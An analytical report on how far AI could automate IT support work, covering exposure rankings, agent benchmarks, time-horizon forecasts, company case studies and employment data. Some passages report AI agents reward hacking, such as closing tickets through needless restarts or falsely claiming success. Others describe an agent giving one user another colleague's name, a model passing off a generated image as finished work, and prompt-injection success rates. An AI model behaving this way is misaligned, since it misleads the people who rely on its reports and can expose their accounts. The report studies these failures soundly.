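Few published rankings single out IT support. One that does is based on "observed exposure", a measure Anthropic published in 2026. The measure counts a task only if it is feasible for AI according to the 2023 scores and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, use that assists a person gets half, and tasks are then weighted by time. Computer user support specialists ranked tenth among all occupations, at 47%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI*.

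The 47% figure means that tasks taking up a good part of technicians' time also appear regularly in Claude's work traffic, whoever the user is. It doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of the job. The figure can also understate AI's role, since many help desks use other companies' models.

The next table compares IT support with four other jobs that people can do largely at a computer. The last column gives Gao and Huang's risk-adjusted score, which they list only for the 15 highest-scoring and 15 lowest-scoring occupations. None of the five jobs is among the lowest 15.

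| Occupation | Anthropic's observed exposure | Top 25 after weighting by time | Gao and Huang's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | Enter | Below 0.64 |
| Customer service representatives | 70% | Drop out | Below 0.64 |
| Computer user support specialists | 47% | No change | Below 0.64 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Below 47% | Drop out | Below 0.64 |
| Creative writers | Below 47% | Enter | 0.64 |

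The task features account for much of this pattern. Programming has automatic checks, plentiful public data and the most money at stake, and developers can test a change before releasing it. Customer service consists mostly of short conversations that companies record, and its mistakes usually do little harm. Bookkeeping has a built-in check, because accounts must balance, but the data are private and errors can have legal consequences. Writing has plentiful data and its mistakes do little harm, but nobody has a good automatic test of quality. In IT support, easy tickets resemble customer service and hard ones resemble programming, but workers must also guard against impostors and handle equipment. The remote part of the job should therefore be automated soon after customer service and programming, while the whole job should take longer. No study in this group compares the jobs feature by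 feature, so this order is an inference.

### Why the rankings disagree

Scores based only on AI capability poorly predict which tasks people use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues tested the 2023 scores on random pairs of tasks rated as feasible, where people used Claude for one task but not the other. The scores ranked the used task higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Their newer scores did so 64–67% of the time. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) puts the exposure of computer and mathematical occupations at 74%, while Anthropic, using the same 2023 work with different weights, puts it at 94%. Actual use of Claude covers only 33% of the group's tasks.

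Allowing for risk lowers the scores of jobs where errors are dangerous, but does not change the overall ranking much. Gao and Huang tried stricter and looser attitudes to risk and got nearly the same order of occupations each time. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes an index that lowers the scores of jobs with interpersonal, legal or physical barriers, and the resulting ranking still has a correlation of 0.84 with an older index that makes no such adjustment. IT support could be an exception, because its risk is concentrated in a few steps, such as identity checks, that a score for the whole occupation hides.

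Workers' preferences suggest yet another order of automation. Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers and found that they favoured handing over 46% of their tasks to AI, mostly to free time for more valuable work. These preferences correlated only weakly (0.17) with what experts thought AI could do. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.3% of Claude's use. Technicians may well want to hand over password resets, but employers decide what to automate, so workers' preferences probably affect how smoothly automation goes more than when it starts.

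Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, combines several of these approaches. It asks whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether customers would buy much more of the service if it became cheaper. It then compares the answers with how people use ChatGPT. Richmond sorts US jobs into four groups:

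| Group | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation in the short term | 18% |
| Likely to be reorganised, possibly with fewer workers | 24% |
| Could grow because of AI | 12% |
| Less change in the short term | 46% |

Demand for software developers is among the most responsive to price, so cheaper software could mean more developers. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of an online customer service representative, although many customers still prefer a person. The published report doesn't classify IT support. By its rules, a technician who works only by phone and chat would probably be in the higher-risk group, since no licence or physical task requires a person and demand for repairs grows little when they get cheaper. A technician who also handles equipment would more likely be in the group of jobs that are reorganised.

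Richmond warns that the groups are not forecasts of job losses, and early employment data don't match them. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in the high-risk group and by 0.6 points in the group where Richmond expects the least change. AI models also estimated the need for a person and how demand would respond, so the framework shares a weakness with most exposure scores: its ratings are largely one AI system's estimates of what another can do. Only tests on real support work can show whether those estimates are right.

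## How well AI does IT and other computer work in tests

Researchers have built many tests of AI agents on computer work, though none covers a whole IT support job. Some use service desk ticketing software, and others use broken networks, office programs or paid freelance projects. Agents improved so quickly in 2026 that a score from the spring can be badly out of date by December.

### Faults, tickets and service desks

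ITBench, a 2025 test led by IBM researchers, covers the hard faults that reach tier 3. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a part of the test in which an agent faces 40 failures on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. The agent reads alerts, event logs, performance measurements and a map of service dependencies, then has to name the root cause in a fixed format. The first agents resolved roughly an eighth of ITBench's faults of this kind.

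EnterpriseOps-Gym is closer to the daily work of a service desk. Its 103 IT workflows cover incidents, recurring problems, planned changes, help articles and user accounts. The agent carries them out in ServiceNow, a ticketing product that many large companies use, and a program then checks the database to see whether the right records changed. An agent therefore can't pass by reassuring a user whose account is still locked, but the check doesn't show whether the person asking was really the employee.

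Both tests measure a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *StarHarness* describes a way to improve harnesses for particular kinds of office work. If an agent works well only after a help desk tunes the harness to its own systems, the help desk is redesigning the work, and the agent is not yet a flexible substitute.

People who report faults are often wrong about them. An employee in a hotel may insist that the company's VPN is down when the hotel's network is blocking it. According to Tseng, Patel and Bogahawatta (2026), earlier network tests gave agents only accurate tickets about real faults. Their benchmark, *FaulT-Bench*, has 200 scenarios on eight simulated networks, including reports of faults that don't exist, tickets that blame the wrong device and tickets that give the wrong cause. They also rewrote 72 misleading tickets in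 the voices of five kinds of user, changing how confident the user sounded and how much checkable detail the ticket gave, while keeping the network the same. The failures of the three agents they tested ranged from constantly overdiagnosing faults, which in real support work can mean replacing working routers, to ending runs without an answer, which leaves the employee waiting.

Newer tests put more weight on reliability. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each, which helps show whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) replaces separate faults with a continuous test in which the system keeps changing, as a real company's does. *Incident-Arena* (2026) concerns what engineers call the last nine, such as the step from 99% to 99.9% success, which cuts failures from ten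 to one per 1,000 tickets.

### Customers and colleagues

The best-known test of customer service with tools is τ-bench, from the AI company Sierra. An AI agent works for a shop or an airline, and another AI model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and access to the customer database, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. When the test appeared in 2024, the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks.

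The test's most useful figure for a help desk is the chance that an agent gets the same task right on every one of several attempts. Help desks get the same few requests every day, so an agent that sometimes mishandles a routine request will do so every week. The first agents had a less than 25% chance of getting a retail task right on all eight attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

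*CirrusBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks drawn from real support tickets at a cloud computing provider. The tasks cover 20 kinds of service, and agents can answer 1,500 of them in words but need tools for the other 425. Agents are scored on whether their answers are correct and how efficiently they resolve the problem. The tickets keep some of the confusion of real customers, although the researchers selected and refined them first.

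TheAgentCompany, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, is a simulated software firm with its own file storage, project tracker and chat system, where AI models play the colleagues. Its 175 tasks include administration, finance and personnel work as well as programming. The best agent in the 2025 version of the study finished about 30% of them without help. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. On a real help desk, a change like this could give one employee's access to somebody else. The models in the study are now well over a year old, and current ones could probably score far higher.

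### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests computer use with 361 tasks on a virtual machine running Linux. Epoch AI describes the tasks as simple but realistic. Examples include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet. People completed 72% of the tasks, and the best AI agent completed about 12% when the test appeared in 2024. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the test's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

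Agents now score higher than the people did, though the comparison is rough because the people took the original test and the agents took a corrected version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), kept by a company that sells such agents, listed the top system at 90.2% in August and Claude Fable 5 working alone at 86.0%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is much harder than the original. An average task takes an agent more than 250 steps, up from fewer than 30, and most tasks depend on information from at least two programs or websites. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* lists examples such as submitting an expenses claim, filling in a visa form, and choosing a hotel suite but stopping before the page where the user enters personal details.

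Scores on this test are much higher with partial credit. In July 2026 the best agent completed only about 20.6% of the tasks in full. With partial credit, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, at about 75 minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. Full completion matters more than partial credit at a help desk. If an agent sets up a new employee's laptop, email and phone but forgets the payroll system, it may earn three-quarters of the marks, but the employee still has to open another ticket.

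### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can deliver work that a client would pay for. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

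When the test was released in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and by October 2026 the best models were completing about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Some of the gain came from adding a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, after which the first agent revises it.

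Human judges were necessary. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge until it agreed with people about older models, then used it on two newer ones. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of it from an image generator. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software, which is the kind of computer use that agents are weakest at. *FaulT-Bench* also relies on an AI judge, so its results could have similar errors.

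The index includes no IT support projects. Many of its projects need drawing or animation skills that IT support never uses, so the figure of a fifth probably understates what AI could do at a help desk. But every freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, whereas a technician often has to find out what the problem is.

AI looks better on OpenAI's GDPval test. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared AI output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The occupations include managers of computer systems but not support technicians. In the first results, in September 2025, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in a little under half of the tasks. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon afterwards, but that the effect on the economy was still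 small.

Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a model can do all the benchmark tasks well and still be unable to do the whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An expert might pass GDPval's tasks for a systems manager by writing a good plan for moving staff to new software. On the job, the manager also has to discover that one department can't move until its old accounting program has a replacement.

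### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon has become the most common measure used in forecasts. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agents' success to the time people needed. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agents work, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

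*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the headline time horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week in the newest tests, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and describe results from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

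Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left that could show its limit. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November tests are also estimates.

The curve also shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer wants more than a coin flip. METR's model can be written as

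success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(β × d)),

where d is the number of doublings between the 50% horizon and the task, and β is about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For 80% success, a task has to be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. For 99%, it has to be about 200 times shorter, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it. The 12 minutes are therefore only an illustration.

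### Extrapolating to a day's work on screen

METR's 2025 analysis of models available that March found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software. In February 2026 Epoch AI noted that such a gap could cut a headline horizon of five hours to three minutes. That assumes a 100-fold gap, while a 40-fold gap would leave 7.5 minutes. Growing from 3 or 7.5 minutes to eight hours would take 7.3 or 6 doublings, respectively. At two doublings a year, the horizon for computer use would reach eight hours in 3 to 3.7 years, during 2029.

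The newest figures point to earlier dates. If the headline horizon is 40 hours and the gap is unchanged, the horizon for computer use is now 24 to 60 minutes, and eight hours is 3 to 4.3 doublings away. Eight hours at 50% success is a poor target for a help desk, because most tickets take minutes and people expect them to be resolved. The table therefore also includes a half-hour ticket at 99% success, which needs a 50% horizon of about 100 hours. In each cell, the earlier date is based on a 40-fold gap and the later date on a 100-fold gap.

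| On-screen task | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours, 50% success | October 2027 to March 2028 | May 2028 to January 2029 |
| Half an hour, 99% success | November 2028 to April 2029 | March to November 2030 |

The gap is the oldest number in the calculation, but the OSWorld scores give a rough check on it. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, or two and a half after METR's correction for tasks that people failed. Putting scores of 86% and 90% into METR's formula gives a horizon of about 20 to 30 minutes for August 2026. That is near the low end of the range above, so the gap doesn't seem to have closed. METR warns that this shortcut can be far off when the horizon is much longer than the test's tasks, as it is here.

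Results from real work may push the dates back again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks the company's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, but in October it was only about a twentieth of the working week METR found.

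In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon for real work, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

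Part of this gap exists because METR measures a task by how long it would take a capable person new to the project, and someone who knows the system can be up to ten times faster. Much of the rest presumably comes from unclear requests and messy systems, which help desks also deal with. If the same twentyfold gap applies to on-screen support work, each date in the table becomes 4.3 doublings later. AI would then reach 99% success on half-hour tickets between 2030 and early 2033.

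Automation could come earlier than these dates for two reasons. First, agents can do much account and software administration through typed commands, and for that work the headline horizon is a better guide than the one for computer use. Second, human technicians do not resolve 99% of tickets at the first attempt. An agent that recognised when it was stuck and passed the ticket on, as a tier 1 technician does, could be useful with a much lower success rate.

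The method also assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people. The Center for AI Safety found that this didn't hold on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took a professional, because models fail at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. Length may predict difficulty only partly in support work, where a long outage is harder than a short one but a two-minute call from an impostor may be harder than either.

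### Epoch AI's trial of three real tasks

In February 2026, two AI agents failed to move an article from one website to another, one of three real work tasks in an Epoch AI trial. The staff member who ran the trial spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted an output as a success only if it was good enough to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
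|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

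Claude Code's site for the economic model, which has more than forty settings, looked right but gave very different predictions from the original. In the article, Claude Opus 4.5 left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover and gave reasons that the data didn't support. About forty comments fixed some problems and introduced others.

The first forecast was about a task that would take a person several days. The author based it partly on METR's trend, expecting a horizon of about one day by the end of 2026. If the horizon is now a working week, the 10% estimate looks too low and the late-2027 date is probably too late. The other two forecasts were not based on such a trend. Progress on OSWorld suggests that moving an article between websites may also be possible before mid-2028, but the long version of that task resembles OSWorld 2.0, where agents still left most tasks unfinished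 in July.

A help desk could copy this method cheaply. A manager could take 50 recent tickets of every kind, give an agent the access a new technician gets, and have an experienced technician judge which results the company would accept, then repeat the test every few months. This would be less rigorous than a published test but would include problems specific to the company, which published tests leave out.

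### Why high scores have not replaced workers

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. The tasks match what a newcomer without background knowledge can do in eight hours. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can also score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can judge. AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

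Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* lists further differences that METR has acknowledged between its tasks and real work. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, rarely limit the agent's resources and seldom punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong for IT support, because tracing a fault through logs is quite like METR's debugging tasks. But the differences do apply to much of the work in an outage, when several people change things at once and a wrong restart can make matters worse.

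In its November update, METR added a few tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own staff could use. The staff found none of the tests good enough, but they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. The models' judgement is therefore improving, though METR has too few such tasks to say how fast.

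An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can benefit from such an agent by finding the kinds of ticket it always gets right and giving it only those. This doesn't work for a flexible substitute, which has to take whatever ticket arrives next.

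OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 35% of those that involved starting it. Support work may have a similar gap between watching for alerts and making changes in response, though this is an inference from research work.

### Cheating and silent failure

An agent that wrongly reports success on a ticket causes more trouble than one that fails openly and takes up some of a technician's time, because nobody looks at the ticket again until the user complains. OpenAI's researchers found that agents' apparently finished work could contain mistakes that took substantial human effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

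Some of these failures are closer to cheating. Reward hacking is when a model passes a check without doing the task, as when an agent recommends a restart to get a ticket closed. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did it in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

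The rates depend on the scenarios. On CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% in October. IT Brew reports that this was the best result and that the next-best model was at 39%. Both tests found large differences between companies' models, and neither test's rates apply directly to ordinary tickets.

Gray Swan points out that even small rates matter at a help desk's volume. If 100 of a help desk's 1,000 monthly tickets offered a tempting shortcut, such as a needless restart, then at Gray Swan's rates GPT-6.2 Astra would take the shortcut about once a month, Fable 5.2 four times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 63 times. A supervisor could probably catch most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 63 shortcuts by checking a sample of tickets, but would have to check nearly every ticket to catch GPT-6.2 Astra's one, which would use up much of the time the agent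 saved.

Gray Swan also tested the models against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against one of Nvidia's models. Kimi is among the strongest models that a company can download and run itself, which would suit an employer that wants to keep its support tickets private. But it would be risky to let Kimi reset passwords in response to an email, given how often the attacks on it succeeded.

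### The result that would best predict replacement

Different tests measure different abilities needed for flexible substitution. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that AI can work out new situations, an ability Erdil doubted in 2025. But the puzzles don't test whether AI can deal with angry users, out-of-date records or other technicians changing the same server.

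The most informative test would be a trial at a help desk that the agent's developers had never seen. The agent would get the same start as a new technician and then take every remote ticket in its queue for several months, including mistaken reports, staged calls from impostors and at least one real outage. Staff would check a random sample of closed tickets some weeks later. The company would compare the agent's work with that of technicians hired at the same time, counting serious mistakes separately from ordinary ones.

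Until somebody runs such a trial, the best published substitute would be the rate at which models fully complete service-desk workflows like those in EnterpriseOps-Gym, measured over repeated attempts and with misleading tickets like those in *FaulT-Bench*. If a model completed nearly all of them every time, with a harness nobody had tuned for the test, that would be good evidence that tier 1 and much of tier 2 had become automatable. A higher GDPval score or a longer time horizon would be much weaker evidence, since models have already done very well on both without being able to fill a technician's job.

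## What has happened at help desks that use AI

Companies have run AI agents on real help desks since about 2024. Nobody set these projects up as trials, and most of the results come from companies that want to save money or sell software. The figures they announce often mean less than they first seem to.

### How a ticket moves through an AI help desk

Suppose an employee writes in the company chat that they can't open the payroll folder. A language model reads the message and decides whether it is a question, a request for access or a fault. Software then searches the company's help articles and past tickets for similar cases, and the model uses the results to choose a procedure. To carry it out, the AI agent needs access to other systems, mainly the directory that lists each account's permissions and the software that manages laptops remotely. It checks the employee's identity, gets approval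 and changes the account, as a technician would, then asks the employee to try again. If the folder opens, the agent closes the ticket. If not, it passes the ticket and the conversation to a technician.

Older help-desk chatbots mostly just pointed users to help articles. According to Dynamic Business' *The best autonomous IT helpdesk tools in 2026*, vendors began to show in 2024 and 2025 that AI agents at large companies could also check a user's identity, make the requested change and confirm it.

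Any of these steps can fail. If the directory still lists a manager who left in March, no one answers the approval request. If the agent isn't allowed to change the firewall, as in the earlier VPN example, it has to hand the ticket over. Some records of past fixes are also incomplete. Noel Temena, founder of the IT training platform Deductive Lab, told IT Brew that technicians who use AI to solve a problem often record the fix but not how they found it. The agent may later find a note that a reinstall worked, but not which symptom led the technician to try it.

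A better model might work out the missing diagnosis, but it would still need permission to change the firewall. Monthly counts of tickets passed to people don't separate failures of diagnosis from lack of permission, so it is hard to tell from them what is holding automation back.

### Palo Alto Networks

The most detailed public case is Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. In August 2024 its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told investors that about 300 people had been handling employees' IT tickets. He said an AI system launched the week before had allowed the company to cut that number by 50%, and the cut could reach 80% (Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024)). A week is too short to show that a system can do the work of 150 people, so the 50% is better read as a plan.

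Later statements support that reading. A company spokesperson told CNBC that the system "can reduce specific head count" in a group of 275 (NBC Miami, *The tech support desk at work is one of the first jobs*). In February 2025 the chief financial officer, Dipak Golechha, said the company was "on track" to reduce contract labour in its IT processes by about 50% by the end of its financial year in July (Palo Alto Networks, *Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The cut was therefore still in progress six months after Arora's announcement, and Golechha spoke only of contractors.

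Palo Alto Networks' 20,000 employees send 280,000 IT tickets a year, and the share handled automatically rose from 12% to 72% within a year of the launch of an agent called Panda AI, according to the company's *Our CIO on Why Security Must Be Built Into AI* (November 2025). How-to questions make up about 20% of tickets, and the agent answers nearly all of them. Automation handles 89% of requests with a predictable outcome, such as those for password resets or access. Faults that need troubleshooting remain the hardest, and the AI mostly gathers information on them before a person takes over.

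As a rough estimate from these figures, if the agent resolved no faults, about 58% of tickets would be predictable requests and 22% would be faults. Faults would then make up about three-quarters of the tickets that still reach a person.

The ticket figures also fit the staffing claim fairly well. At 14 tickets per employee, the 15,000 employees of 2024 would have sent about 210,000 a year. With 12% automated, the 300 support staff would have handled about 185,000, or 620 each. By late 2025, people would have been handling about 78,000 a year, or 520 each if 150 staff remained. Tickets handled by people would then have fallen by 58% and staff by 50%. The estimate assumes that the cut happened as planned and that employees asked for help as often as before. On these figures, each person handled fewer than three tickets per working day, which suggests that many tickets took hours or that the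 team did other work too.

Palo Alto Networks used AI differently in customer support. Golechha reported that an AI assistant had roughly halved the time to resolve a case, and that the team was taking on more cases while adding fewer staff than in the past. Arora had said that new hires with the assistant were as productive after three months as colleagues with three or four years' experience. If that is right, the assistant makes experience less valuable but also makes beginners worth hiring.

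### Hires avoided and cuts reversed

ServiceNow, the ticketing company, claims a saving that is hard to check. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said in December 2026 that without AI agents the company would have hired 6,000 more people that year. IT Pro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* points out that ServiceNow had grown by fewer than 3,000 people the year before and had never added 6,000 in one year. The company also cut 1,000 jobs earlier in 2026. The 6,000 figure depends on a forecast that nobody outside the company has seen, and it covers all departments, not just support.

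Some companies that replaced people in customer service later changed course. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls. The staff union said calls were rising, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. Both cases show that an employer can misjudge how much work an AI has taken over, though neither involved an internal IT desk.

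Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, expects many more reversals. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that 30% of all employees replaced by AI would be rehired by 2029 unless employers planned better. For IT desks, Gartner's Chris Matchett predicted in 2024 that companies would abandon half of their AI projects by 2027 because of costs, risks or poor returns. IT Pro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles* cites a survey by the software company Orgvue in which 38% of British business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had acted too hastily.

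In other cases, the company never had an AI system in place. The same article quotes J. P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester, who says that clients regularly ask how to replace a fifth of their staff with AI, and that nine times out of ten they have no tested system ready. US employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to IBTimes Australia's *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?* If Gownder is right, many of those cuts had more to do with company finances than with what AI can do.

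### Why a resolution rate is not a labour saving

Vendors usually advertise a resolution rate, the share of tickets their AI closes without human help. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) reports a Gartner forecast that AI agents will resolve 80% of issues but lower costs by only 30%. The gap arises partly because AI takes the quickest tickets first. In the earlier example, closing 60% of tickets saved 21% of the hours.

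A vendor's counting method can widen the gap. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 tickets a month and connects its AI agent to the systems behind 500 of them. The agent closes 400, and the vendor reports a rate of 80%. But 100 of those users gave up or came back the next day with the same problem, so the agent resolved 300 tickets, or 30% of the total. At six minutes each, that saves 30 hours, about a tenth of the desk's work if the rest of the month resembles the earlier example. Keeping the help articles up to date uses up some of those hours.

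A rate can also include work that older software had already taken over. Matchett told CNBC that companies keep tickets away from technicians mainly by ordinary means, such as automated password resets, good help articles and a clear request form. Palo Alto Networks says its 72% came from redesigned procedures and conventional automation as well as from AI. The company still saved that work, but the figure overstates the AI model's contribution.

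AI also creates tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a Danish survey of 25,000 workers. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included checking the AI's output and fitting it into existing procedures. At a help desk, someone has to read the conversations that went wrong and correct the article that misled the agent.

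### What staffing surveys show

The most cited figures come from Gartner's surveys of customer service leaders. In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 of them and found that 20% had cut staff because of AI, while 55% had stable staffing and were handling more customers (Gartner, 2025). It also found that 42% of organisations were hiring for new AI-related jobs. In the same survey, over 80% expected to reduce the number of agents (Gartner, *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths*, 2025).

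Gartner asked 275 leaders again in July and August 2026, and 21% had cut staff because of AI. The average cut among them was 16.7%, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*. If the organisations were all the same size, the cuts would come to about 3.5% of all their human agents. With samples this small, the margin of error is four or five percentage points, so the rise from 20% to 21% could easily be chance. Over roughly the same period, AI agents improved enormously on tests of computer work. Only 4% of the leaders had got the return they expected from AI, according to IT-Online's *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026).

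Counting only job cuts attributed to AI may miss slower reductions. According to destinationCRM's *Service and Support Leaders Expand Human Agent Responsibilities*, another Gartner survey found that 63% of service leaders were shrinking their front-line staff by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made or planned layoffs up to early 2027. About 85% were giving remaining staff more duties. This pattern would appear first as fewer openings for beginners.

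All of these surveys are about customer service. IT desks serve colleagues, who can't switch to a competitor, so an employer might tolerate a worse AI there. But a mistake with an employee's account can expose the whole company. Employees have been reluctant too. When Gartner asked more than 5,000 people how they would most like to solve a technology problem at work, fewer than 10% chose a chatbot, according to the CNBC story of late 2024.

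Employees may also get help from AI that their company doesn't provide. Customers are about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside tool such as ChatGPT as to the company's own chatbot, according to IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* (2026). An employee who does the same with a printer fault never opens a ticket, so the help desk has less work, but its resolution rate doesn't count the problem.

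### What employment data show

So far, US employment in computer support has not fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2% more jobs in 2025 than in 2024. But who gets hired can change even if total employment is stable, and most of the research concerns young workers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used US payroll records to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. They controlled for firm-wide shocks, so a company that shrank all its departments equally would not count as evidence of an effect from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports their main result as a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

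Payroll records don't show which employers use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey of chatbot use to Danish records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations, including IT support. They compared how outcomes changed after chatbots arrived for workers and workplaces that adopted them and for those that didn't. They found no effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and on average they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Jobs for young people in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, and IT support was one of the main destinations. It requires no formal qualification, so AI may have helped people into the job.

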